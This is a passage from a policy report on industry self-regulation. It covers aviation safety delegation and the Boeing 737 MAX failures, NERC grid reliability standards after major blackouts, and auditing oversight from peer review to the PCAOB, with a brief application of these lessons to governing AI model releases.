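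The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) weighted accidents by severity to choose among projects. Its *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) expresses the result in "full planeload equivalents". An accident that kills everyone aboard counts as one, whether the aircraft carries 50 people or 300, and an accident that kills half of them counts as a half. This is a better measure of a passenger's risk than a count of deaths, because a crash in a larger aircraft does not make flying more dangerous for each passenger.

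CAST then estimated how much of this past risk its measures would have removed. For example, if a warning device would prevent 80 per cent of a certain kind of crash and half the fleet has it, then in a simple version of the calculation it removes 40 per cent of the risk from those crashes. Matthews reported that CAST's measures had removed 73 per cent of the total risk by late 2007, at an estimated cost of $540 million.

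That figure is an estimate by the group that chose the measures. The better-known figure is a fall of 83 per cent, which SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* attributes to CAST's measures. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* dates the fall to 1998 to 2008, but also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities. Accounts of the target also differ, since GAO described it as a cut in fatal accidents per million flight hours.

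The FAA's wording is more accurate. One of CAST's most important measures was a device that warns pilots when they are flying towards high ground. The FAA made it compulsory for airliners by 2005, so some of the credit given to CAST's voluntary programme belongs to a regulation. Fatal accidents are also so rare that a single crash can change the rate greatly. CAST counted 65 serious accidents from 2000 to 2022, which added up to only 13.9 full planeloads. Its risk figures for 1987 to 2000 left out deliberate attacks.

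Even so, the improvement was large. From February 2009 until January 2025, no American airliner had a crash that killed more than one passenger. Then an army helicopter collided with a regional jet near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. That March, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, published findings from voluntary reports and FAA data going back to 2011. At least once a month, on average, a jet's pilots had received an automated warning to avoid a helicopter near the airport. Pilots had reported the danger, but nobody with the power to move the helicopter route had moved it.

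The FAA and the industry have since made CAST part of a single national body that also covers private flying, helicopters and drones, according to Commercial UAV News. This may make it easier to notice a danger that involves both helicopters and jets.

### How a manufacturer's employees act for the FAA

A new airliner needs several approvals before it can carry passengers. A type certificate confirms that the design meets the FAA's safety rules. A production certificate confirms that the factory can build that design reliably. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to fly.

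Each design approval depends on thousands of smaller findings, such as that a bracket holding a fuel pipe will not crack when the wing bends. A Boeing engineer designs the bracket and calculates the stresses on it. Another Boeing employee may then check the calculations against the FAA's standard and sign on the agency's behalf.

The second employee belongs to an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a company unit to which the FAA has delegated some of its tasks. Boeing pays the people in this unit, whom the FAA calls unit members, but they represent the FAA when they make these findings.

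The government has relied on private individuals for some of this work since the 1920s. For decades it appointed individual engineers at each manufacturer, who dealt directly with government specialists. Under the ODA system, which took effect in 2009, the FAA instead delegates the work to the company, which picks the employees and has them report to its own managers. This saved the FAA a lot of supervision but gave the company more influence over the people checking its designs.

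### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing answered with the 737 MAX, an update of an aircraft that first flew in 1967. The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. As a result, the nose rose too easily in some steep manoeuvres.

Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Two small vanes on the nose measured the angle at which the aircraft met the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If the measured angle was too steep, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. If that vane gave a false reading, MCAS could push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

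Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and let it move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A pilot could move the tail back with a switch, but if the vane still gave a high reading, MCAS started again five seconds later.

By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing's ODA. The delegated work included the safety assessment that covered MCAS. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and correct it within a few seconds. They did not test how pilots would react when a faulty vane also set off several other alarms.

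In 2020, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA had not concentrated on MCAS because Boeing had presented it as a small change to an existing system. Some FAA test pilots knew that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful in 2016. But the FAA's main certification engineers said they did not, and Boeing had not sent them documents describing the change. The engineers first reviewed MCAS in detail in January 2019, after the first crash.

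The FAA officials who set pilot training also did not know that MCAS could work at low speed. Boeing had a strong reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator time. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, believing that MCAS worked only at high speed. Forkner learned otherwise that November and did not tell the FAA.

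Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A jury acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, of fraud in 2022. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers withheld information from him.

### The two crashes and their investigations

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack vane that read about 21 degrees too high. The aircraft's automated MCAS software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

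The same aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew work out that they should switch off the electric motor that moved the tail, and they landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's report left out important details. Mechanics therefore did not understand how serious the fault was, and the next crew had no proper warning.

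That December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. It relied on a notice to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed soon after take-off, killing 157 people. Its vane had also failed. The pilots switched off the electric motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail enough by hand. When they turned the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

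Investigators attributed the crashes to more than MCAS. The Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors, including poor maintenance and the crew's response. Ethiopia's final report concentrated on MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but thought the report said too little about the crew. Still, both crews faced a failure that Boeing had wrongly assumed pilots would handle easily, and Lion Air's pilots had never heard of MCAS.

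An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The FAA had about 45 people overseeing an ODA of roughly 1,500. The inspector general also found in 2021 that the FAA had lacked a complete understanding of MCAS, Aviacion al Dia reported. Yet Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, according to Insurance Journal (2021). A company and its regulator could therefore follow the process and still approve a dangerous design.

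The House Transportation Committee reported the clearest example of the conflict inside the ODA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees who were authorised to act for the FAA knew of the test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who replied reported undue pressure.

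Delegation meant that the people best placed to question the changes to MCAS worked for Boeing, which would lose money if the FAA took a closer look. Delegation was not the only cause of the crashes. An FAA engineer who had received Boeing's original description of MCAS might also have approved it, and the agency's decision to keep the aircraft flying after the first crash had nothing to do with delegation.

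### The case for delegation

In January 2020, a committee of aviation experts appointed by the Transportation Department found the certification process effective and recommended improving delegation rather than ending it. Its members thought returning to direct government certification could make flying less safe, because the FAA would have less time for the most difficult questions.

Supporters of delegation can point to the difference in staffing. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on a travel blog, says the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has 40,000 or more engineers of all kinds. These figures are rough, and most of Boeing's engineers do not work on certification. But even a much larger FAA could not check every part, and someone who has designed landing gear for twenty years is likely to notice faults that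 a generalist would miss.

Delegated certification also has a long safety record. In 1993, Congress's auditors reported that the FAA was delegating up to 95 per cent of its certification work. The Boeing 777 was certified under that system, entered service in 1995 and had no crash that killed a passenger until 2013. The small number of airline crashes caused by faulty designs in the 1990s and 2000s shows that letting manufacturers judge their own products does not always lead to disaster.

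This is a good defence of delegating routine work. Thousands of engineers understand how a bracket fails, and the FAA's standard leaves little room for argument. With a new system such as MCAS, the main question is often whether the company's assumptions are right. The FAA needs its own experts to judge that, and it needs to know that the system exists and what it does.

### What Congress changed in 2020

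In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept the ODA system but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must now approve new unit members individually. It must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical design features.

Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's path without a command from the pilot, and about later changes to them. This rule deals directly with what happened to MCAS. The Act also protects unit members who speak to the FAA and lets the agency fine managers who interfere with them.

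Enforcement was slow. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) examined 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had reported. The FAA had closed only 14, after an average of 335 days, and the rest had been open for an average of more than 454 days. In many cases Boeing had not given enough detail for the FAA to judge whether the company had dealt with the allegation properly, and the FAA had not made Boeing provide more.

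A unit member who complains about her manager may wait more than a year for an answer while still working for him. The Act also created an expert panel, which reported on Boeing in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised its ODA to make retaliation harder, but that managers could still punish a unit member through her salary or her place on a list for lay-offs. Employees also doubted that Boeing's senior managers cared as much about safety as they claimed.

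### The door plug

By then Boeing had had another accident. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a 737 MAX shortly after Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, but the window and middle seats beside the hole happened to be empty. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier.

Boeing factory workers had opened the panel so that others could replace damaged rivets nearby. They closed it without putting back the four bolts that held it in place, and nobody recorded the job, so no inspector knew to check it. In June 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to train and supervise its workers properly. It also criticised the FAA for not dealing effectively with Boeing's repeated problems with recording such work.

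The FAA itself was responsible for certifying the Alaska aircraft. It had taken back the power to issue airworthiness certificates from Boeing for the 737 MAX in November 2019, after the MCAS crashes, and for the 787 in February 2022, because of production faults. Neither FAA inspectors nor a Boeing employee doing the same inspection could have seen missing bolts behind a finished cabin wall. Some accounts wrongly treat the accident as a failure of self-certification. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026), for instance, gives it as the reason Boeing lost the power to issue the certificates.

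The FAA also had trouble overseeing the factory before an aircraft reached that stage. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, far above its minimum of 54. But inspectors could choose what to look at, and tended to choose what they already knew. They mostly visited during weekday first shifts, although Boeing did some of the work at other times. The 737 and 787 together have more than 6,800 final assembly processes, and the FAA kept no full list of those it had checked.

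After the accident, the FAA limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month and conducted a special audit. A memo from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) cites 23 examples from that audit of employees who failed to follow procedures or lacked the necessary skill. Fortune (2025) reported that the FAA later sought $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The production limit cost Boeing far more than the fines would, because it earned no revenue from aircraft it could not build, and each one sells for much more than $3.1 million.

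### How Boeing regained its authority

FAA officials had first asked to return the certificates to Boeing in August 2023, five months before the door-plug accident. The official who drafted the request thought that quality was steadily improving, but the DOT Office of Inspector General checked the same data and found that the average number of faults FAA inspectors recorded on each 737 had risen by nearly three between December 2020 and July 2023. For the 787, the FAA had data from only three inspections.

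The officials behind the request also did not know about the open complaints of undue pressure. When auditors asked what standard Boeing had to meet to regain its authority, the FAA could not produce one. The inspector general recommended that the agency set specific, measurable criteria.

The FAA returned the authority in stages. It renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in May 2025. From 29 September, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. According to Virginia Business' *FAA restores Boeing's self-certification for 737 Max, 787* (2025), the limit of 38 aircraft a month was still in force. The FAA raised it to 42 in October.

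On 20 July 2026, Boeing regained the authority to certify all new aircraft of both types. The FAA (2026) explained that its inspections and Boeing's had produced comparable findings over eight months. It said it would now use its inspectors earlier in production, where they could do more good. The missing bolts support this plan, because an inspector would have had to check for them before the cabin wall went on.

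Having Boeing's employees and the FAA alternate weeks was a sensible test, because if the employees had been overlooking faults, they should have recorded fewer than the FAA did. But they knew that the FAA would compare the results, and they will have less reason to be careful now that the comparisons have stopped. The FAA's announcement did not say how many faults each side found, so outsiders cannot judge how close the results were.

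The plan also depends on the FAA having enough inspectors. In March 2026, the Transportation Department's deputy inspector general told Congress that staff shortages made it hard for the FAA to complete all its required inspections, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026). The FAA sometimes did virtual inspections when an inspector would normally need to be there in person.

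### Why reporting a mistake differs from approving a product

A pilot who flies too high may be the only person who notices, so she can keep quiet. The FAA overcomes this by giving her something in return for reporting it, and she loses little by being honest. Her airline also has little to lose, because learning from her mistake makes it safer without giving its competitors an advantage, and they can learn from the mistake too.

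A unit member who refuses to approve a design may delay an aircraft that hundreds of her colleagues have worked on for years. Her employer loses money, perhaps to a competitor whose aircraft is ready sooner. The company wants her to approve the design, and it controls her pay. Promising her confidentiality or protection from fines would not remove this pressure. She needs a job that her manager cannot threaten, and the FAA needs enough knowledge to check her decision.

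A bad answer can also be harder to catch in delegated certification than in voluntary reporting. If one pilot hides a mistake, another may report the same problem later. But once a unit member has approved a design, everyone else may assume it is safe and stop looking. Airlines bought the MAX and trained their pilots on the understanding that someone had checked MCAS properly.

A company can report faults well and still judge its own work poorly. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, Boeing itself disclosed about 63 per cent of the nearly 1,100 Boeing violations that the FAA handled between fiscal years 2021 and 2023. Those disclosures were useful, but they covered only what Boeing had noticed and chosen to report. During the same period, its aircraft were reaching the FAA's final inspection with more faults.

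An AI standards body such as SAFA would face both problems. Its planned incident-reporting rules could borrow much from aviation, including a neutral party to receive reports and limited protection for people who report honest mistakes. When a company decides whether its own model is safe to release, its safety staff are in much the same position as Boeing's unit members, except that they do not represent a government agency that can overrule their employer.

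## Electricity and auditing: voluntary regimes that Congress replaced

For decades, American power companies and accounting firms policed themselves under rules that no law required them to follow. Congress ended this in auditing in 2002, after Enron collapsed, and in electricity in 2005, after the largest blackout in North American history. It gave both jobs to private bodies rather than government departments. The electricity industry kept its own standards body, whose rules became legally binding, and a new regulator took over inspecting auditors.

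### A grid that ran on peer pressure

On 9 November 1965, a blackout cut power to 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. Neighbouring power companies connect their lines so that each can draw on the others when a power station fails, but a fault can also spread through those connections within seconds. In 1967 a bill in Congress proposed a council to coordinate the companies. The bill failed, but the companies founded a council themselves in June 1968, which made a law seem unnecessary. NERC's *Milestones*, the industry body's own chronology, credits the bill with prompting them to do so.

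That body is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Its most important rule requires operators to run the grid so that losing any single line or power station cannot set off a spreading blackout. Suppose three equal lines supply a city, each carrying 60 per cent of its capacity. If one fails, the other two carry 90 per cent each and the city keeps its power. If each had been carrying 80 per cent, losing one would push the others to 120 per cent, and they would soon fail too. After losing a line, an operator had 30 minutes to prepare the grid to lose another.

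NERC relied on "reciprocity, peer pressure and the mutual self-interest" of the companies to secure compliance, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Nuclear utilities had similar reasons to watch one another, but the NRC could also close their plants. No agency could enforce NERC's rules. After New York City lost power in 1977, Congress allowed the federal government to propose voluntary reliability standards, but the government never did.

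Peer pressure weakened in the 1990s, when many power companies that had helped one another began to compete. NERC's board declared in 1992 that compliance should be mandatory. After two blackouts in the West in 1996, some companies there agreed to pay fines if they broke certain rules. The next year, a panel appointed by NERC and another at the Energy Department both called for a federal law to give NERC's rules legal force. Congress passed one eight years later.

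### The 2003 blackout

FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, also ran the power lines around Cleveland and Akron. At 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software in its control room stopped working, and the operators did not notice. From 15:05, three of its main lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, although none was carrying more than its rated load. Neighbouring companies called about odd readings, but the operators' screens showed nothing wrong.

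At 16:05:57 another major line shut down under the extra load. Within about seven minutes the failure had spread across eight states and Ontario, and about 50 million people had lost power, some of them for four days. The Task Force, which the American and Canadian governments set up the next day, estimated the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion.

NERC's investigators found seven violations of its policies:

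- FirstEnergy did not return its grid to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing the first line.
- FirstEnergy did not warn neighbouring companies of the emergency.
- FirstEnergy did not use its analysis software to assess the state of its grid.
- FirstEnergy's monitoring equipment did not properly alert its operators.
- The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which coordinated the grid in that region, did not warn the other coordinators.
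- MISO used out-of-date data to make decisions in real time.
- MISO and PJM, the coordinator of a neighbouring region, had no joint procedure for a problem near their boundary.

This list does not include FirstEnergy's failure to trim trees, the common cause of the three line failures, because NERC's standards did not require trimming. Other standards were so vague that FirstEnergy could interpret them to allow poor practice. NERC and the industry had known about some of these gaps but had been slow to close them. The Task Force held the companies at least as responsible as NERC for the weak standards, because the companies drafted and voted on them.

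Audits had little effect either. Regional councils checked companies irregularly, and companies that did badly were not required to correct anything. NERC had audited the plans of MISO and PJM in late 2002, but some of the auditors' recommendations had still not been carried out by the time of the 2003 blackout.

The Task Force concluded that clear, mandatory standards "might have averted" the start of the blackout. That caution is reasonable, because the threat of a fine does not repair software. But investigators calculated that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the loss of 61,800. A penalty for failing to act gives an operator a reason to make such a cut, even though his own customers will certainly blame him for the small blackout it causes and the larger one may never happen.

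### NERC drafts and FERC decides

The Energy Policy Act of August 2005 authorised a self-regulatory organisation to write binding reliability standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the agency that regulates electricity transmission between states, gave the job to NERC in July 2006.

NERC's standards still begin with the industry. A drafting team, mostly company engineers, drafts each standard and publishes it for comment. Power companies, large consumers and others then vote on it. It needs a two-thirds majority, with votes weighted so that no group can outvote the rest by sheer numbers. NERC's independent board adopts the standard and files it with FERC. If FERC approves the standard, it also decides when the standard takes effect, as Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4* explains.

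FERC can return a standard it dislikes or order NERC to write one on a particular subject, but it cannot write the standard itself. The SEC, by contrast, can change FINRA's rules without waiting for FINRA. If FERC wants a stricter tree-trimming rule, it has to describe the problem to NERC and wait for NERC's drafting team to revise the rule.

In March 2007 FERC approved 83 standards, though it told NERC to improve 56 of them. The standards became enforceable on 18 June. One now requires companies to keep trees a minimum distance from major lines and to inspect those lines every year. NERC delegates most of the monitoring to regional bodies, but it can fine a company up to $1 million a day, a limit since raised for inflation. FERC can review the fine or impose its own.

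Nobody could fine FirstEnergy for breaking NERC's policies in 2003. In February 2008 an engineer at Florida Power & Light switched off two layers of protection while investigating a faulty switch, and nearly a million customers lost power. The next year the company agreed to pay $25 million.

### Fourteen winters

A power station can fail when water freezes in the narrow pipes that connect its gauges. Insulating and heating the pipes prevents this, but an owner in Texas may pay for the work and then see no severe frost for ten years.

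In early February 2011, freezing weather shut down power stations across the Southwest, and operators cut off more than four million customers at various times. Investigators from FERC and NERC noted that many Texas plants had also frozen in 1989. Utility Dive reported that their findings became voluntary recommendations for plant owners. Cold weather endangered the grid again in 2014 and 2018. The February 2021 failure was the fourth such event in ten years, according to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021).

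That failure, in February 2021, was far worse. It left over 4.5 million people without electricity in Texas alone, some of them for four days (American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*). State officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm. FERC and NERC's final report, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), found that 1,045 generating units failed or lost output. In 81 per cent of the failures caused by freezing, the air was warmer than the lowest temperature the owner said the unit was designed for.

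FERC's chairman, Richard Glick, complained that the 2011 recommendations "were not acted on", according to Daily Energy Insider's *FERC, NERC call for greater industry preparedness to prevent winter outages*. But FERC shared the blame, because it had been able to order NERC to write a winter standard since 2005 and still left the industry with only advice after the 2011 freeze. Glick promised that this time FERC would not let anyone ignore or weaken the recommendations.

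NERC was already drafting its first winter standard, prompted by a cold spell in January 2018, when the 2021 storm struck. FERC approved the standard in August 2021, and it took effect in April 2023, more than five years after the cold spell. In December 2022, before it took effect, another storm disabled power stations across the eastern half of the country. The standard required plant owners to have a plan for cold weather and to train their staff, but it did not require a plant to keep running at any particular temperature.

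The 2021 inquiry recommended tougher requirements for plant owners. According to BIC Magazine, these included protecting vulnerable components, refitting existing plants to withstand extreme local weather, and drawing up a plan to correct the problem after any failure caused by freezing. NERC turned the recommendations into a further standard with a numerical test. An owner works out the temperature below which the site has spent only 0.2 per cent of winter hours since 2000, or about four hours in an average winter. The plant must be able to run at that temperature unless the owner can justify an exemption.

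The exemption caused most of the trouble. FERC approved the standard in February 2023 but objected that the exemption was too vague. In June 2024 it approved a second version, which took effect that October, but told NERC that the exemption still left owners too much discretion. A third version came into force in October 2025, fourteen years after the 2011 freeze.

Texas acted much faster. Its legislature passed a law within four months of the 2021 storm, and the state utility commission gave power stations until 1 December of that year to make their first preparations. The commission wrote the rule itself and did not need plant owners to vote for it. It also saved time by largely requiring owners, in the first stage, to carry out recommendations that experts had made after the 2011 freeze.

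The industry's method has some advantages. Engineers who run wind farms in Minnesota and gas plants in Texas can spot a requirement that makes sense in only one of those places, and owners may comply more willingly with a rule they helped to write. These are good reasons to consult the industry, but weaker grounds for giving companies a vote on how much to spend on protecting everyone else. NERC's board first used a special procedure for overcoming deadlock in 2024, after voters had repeatedly rejected a standard on solar farms and batteries.

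No grid operator had to cut off customers during the severe cold of January 2024 or January 2025. Binding standards and the Texas rules probably helped, but neither storm hit Texas as hard as the one in 2021. NERC's standards also have a large gap, because neither FERC nor NERC can order gas producers to protect their wells from frost. Shortages of fuel, mostly natural gas, caused almost a third of the failures in 2021.

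### Accountants reviewing accountants

A publicly traded company must hire an outside auditor to check its accounts. The company pays the auditor, as AI companies will under the White House Accord, although investors are the people who most need the auditor to be critical.

In the mid-1970s, several large bankruptcies and reports that American companies had bribed foreign officials led Congress to consider regulating auditors. The profession's trade association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), responded in 1977 with its own system. Every firm that audited public companies would have another firm review its work every three years, and a Public Oversight Board of five people from outside the profession's leadership would oversee the reviews.

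Reviewers examined a firm's quality-control procedures and checked a sample of audits to see whether its staff had followed them. A committee of accountants then considered the reviewers' report and published it. Staff of the Public Oversight Board attended some reviews and read the papers from others. According to the board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002), about 1,200 firms belonged to the scheme and audited some 17,000 public companies.

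The largest firms generally reviewed one another. In 2001 Deloitte & Touche reviewed Arthur Andersen, and KPMG reviewed Ernst & Young. A firm that gave a harsh review could expect another large firm to review it before long, and critics pointed out that none of the largest firms had ever failed a peer review. Smaller firms fared worse: in December 2001 the scheme voted to expel a small practice that had received an adverse report and not made the improvements it had promised.

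The AICPA was slow to discipline auditors. It could not compel testimony or protect its files from people suing the auditor, so it usually waited two or three years for a lawsuit to end before it investigated. These investigations then took 18 months on average, according to GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002). The heaviest penalty was loss of AICPA membership, since only a state board could take away an accountant's licence.

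The accounting firms also funded the Public Oversight Board, which the SEC had asked to conduct special reviews of whether the big firms were independent of their clients. In January 2000, an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers disclosed more than 8,000 violations of the independence rules, which among other things restrict auditors from owning shares in companies they audit. In May, the AICPA section through which the firms funded the board refused to pay for the reviews. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, called the refusal the worst incident in his 17 years on the board.

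The board agreed to carry out more limited reviews and asked the firms for documents in July 2001, but six months later it still had not received them. In the meantime it had gained a formal charter, but one that capped its annual budget at $5.2 million. The AICPA had also refused to make the board the client of the peer reviews, so reviewers still answered to the profession.

### Andersen's favourable review

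Enron, an energy trader in Houston, used partnerships and other separate entities to hide its debts. Arthur Andersen audited Enron's accounts and also sold it consulting services. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from its other work for Enron.

In November 2001, less than a week before Deloitte was due to present its review of Andersen, Enron announced that it would restate more than four years of accounts. Deloitte extended its review, examining a sample of audits from Andersen's Houston office and how Andersen handled the kinds of transaction that had caused trouble at Enron. The Public Oversight Board's staff spent about 700 hours overseeing the review.

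Nobody reviewed the Enron audits themselves, because the scheme normally excluded any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, and investors had already begun to sue. The profession excluded these audits because a plaintiff might obtain the reviewers' papers and use them in court, but the exclusion kept reviewers away from the audits most likely to have gone wrong.

Enron went bankrupt on 2 December. A month later Andersen announced that Deloitte had reviewed 240 of its audits and found "reasonable assurance" that its quality controls met professional standards (Los Angeles Times, *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*). But Deloitte criticised some of Andersen's documentation, its communications with clients' audit committees and the letters in which managers vouch for their accounts (Accountancy Age, *Andersen audits slated by DTT*, 2002). The board's staff agreed with the favourable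 conclusion.

The Public Oversight Board pointed out that a favourable report did not guarantee any individual audit. Andersen's other audits might have been adequate. But in June 2001 Andersen had paid $7 million to settle SEC charges over its audits of Waste Management, another company that had greatly overstated its profits. Andersen received a favourable report even after both scandals, so such reports gave investors very little information.

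On 17 January 2002 the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, announced a plan for a new private regulator of auditors. He had discussed it with the profession but not with the board, whose members voted three days later to disband. Charles Bowsher, the board's chairman and a former Andersen partner, wrote to Pitt that the board could not oversee auditors effectively and that "it would mislead the public to seem to do so" (Bowsher 2002). Seven years later Bowsher led the review of FINRA's failures over Madoff and Stanford.

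### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

The House passed a fairly mild audit bill in April 2002. In June a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice over the destruction of Enron documents, and ten days later the telephone company WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted that it had hidden $3.8 billion in expenses. The Senate passed a tougher bill on 15 July. The Congressional Research Service's *Auditing and Its Regulators* records part of this sequence. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005, but the firm had stopped auditing public companies by then.

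The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit corporation. Before disbanding, Bowsher's board had published a plan for a similar regulator, with its own inspectors and a source of income the profession could not cut off.

Every year, the PCAOB's employees inspect the firms that audit more than 100 public companies. They inspect smaller firms at least once every three years. They choose which audits to examine, including audits that are the subject of a lawsuit. The PCAOB publishes its findings on those audits without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for a year and publishes them only if the firm has not dealt with them properly.

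Public companies pay for the PCAOB through a compulsory fee based mainly on the value of their shares, and since 2010 brokers have contributed too. An accounting firm therefore cannot stop an investigation by withholding its dues. The PCAOB had a budget of about $400 million in 2025. It can demand documents and testimony, fine a firm, or cancel its registration, without which the firm cannot audit public companies.

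The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members, at most two of whom may be current or former certified public accountants. It approves the budget and every auditing standard, and it can review penalties. Originally it could dismiss a member only for serious misconduct or failure. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down that protection in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* because it left the members too far from the president's control, and the SEC can now remove them at will.

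### Deficient audits and stolen plans

PCAOB inspectors count an audit as deficient if the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion, even if the company's accounts are correct. For example, an auditor might have accepted a company's estimate of what its unsold goods were worth without checking recent prices.

The PCAOB found such deficiencies in 29 per cent of the audits it inspected in 2020, 40 per cent in 2022, 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. At the four largest American firms, the rate fell from 26 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2024. These percentages do not measure the quality of audits in general, because inspectors concentrate on risky clients and difficult subjects, and change which subjects they examine from year to year. Still, the inspectors regularly find serious faults at firms that peer reviewers had always passed.

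Poor inspection results gave firms a motive to cheat. KPMG did badly in the inspections of the mid-2010s, and in 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential information, including which KPMG audits his former colleagues planned to inspect. Others at the PCAOB supplied later lists. Senior KPMG partners had staff review the chosen audits and improve the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in 2017, after someone at KPMG reported it and the firm told the regulators. KPMG admitted the facts in 2019 and paid the SEC $50 million.

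The theft shows that KPMG took the inspections seriously. It also shows how much a regulator with independent funding can still depend on the industry for staff. The PCAOB needs inspectors who understand large audits. Most of them learned the work at the firms they inspect, and those firms can offer them better-paid jobs later.

### The PCAOB under a less friendly SEC

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. Supporters thought it was wasteful to have two regulators for one profession. Opponents feared that the SEC, which was losing staff, would inspect less. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the measure did not belong in a budget bill, and the senators dropped it.

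The SEC had ample power to change the PCAOB without Congress. Its new chairman, Paul Atkins, asked the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, to resign, and she left in July 2025. The following month the PCAOB postponed a major standard on firms' quality controls by a year, to December 2026. In January 2026 the SEC named Demetrios Logothetis, a former partner at Ernst & Young, as the PCAOB's new chairman, along with three other new members. It also approved a PCAOB budget of about $362 million for 2026, 9 per cent less than the year before.

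Some of this may be sensible economy, and the firms had complained that the new standard was costly. But although accounting firms could no longer withhold money from their overseer as they had in 2000, the SEC could. An agency with strong powers over a private regulator can use them to weaken it as easily as to correct it.

### Why NERC survived

NERC had asked for enforceable rules for more than ten years before it got them. Most of its members had reason to agree, because a careless neighbour could black out their customers. The accounting firms, by contrast, had capped their overseer's budget and withheld documents from it. A bad audit by Andersen did not affect the accounts of Deloitte's clients, so other firms had less to gain from exposing it.

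Expertise was also easier to transfer to a regulator in auditing than in electricity. An accountant who joins the PCAOB can read another firm's working papers much as he did before. The people who run a particular grid are the ones who know it, and Congress may have been right to let them draft the standards. But this also let companies delay rules that would cost them money, as happened with the winter standards. The PCAOB writes its own standards without needing a vote from the firms.

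The weaknesses that the disasters exposed in both industries were already at least partly known. Two panels had told the government in 1997 that the grid needed binding rules, and the accounting profession had publicly cut off funding for its overseer 18 months before Enron failed. The electricity law still took two years to pass after 50 million people lost power, because its sponsors had put it into a larger energy bill that stalled in the Senate over the liability of companies that made a petrol additive.

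## Chemicals and offshore drilling: safety programmes run by trade associations

American chemical makers still run their safety programme, Responsible Care, through their trade association. Congress never took it over, although it did take over the rules for the power grid. In 2011 the oil industry's association set up a safety body for offshore drilling. Both associations also lobby the government for their members, so each promotes safety while opposing some safety rules.

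### Bhopal and the six codes

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The reaction released a cloud of poisonous gas that killed thousands of people in the surrounding districts. In August 1985, a leak from another Union Carbide plant, in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital.

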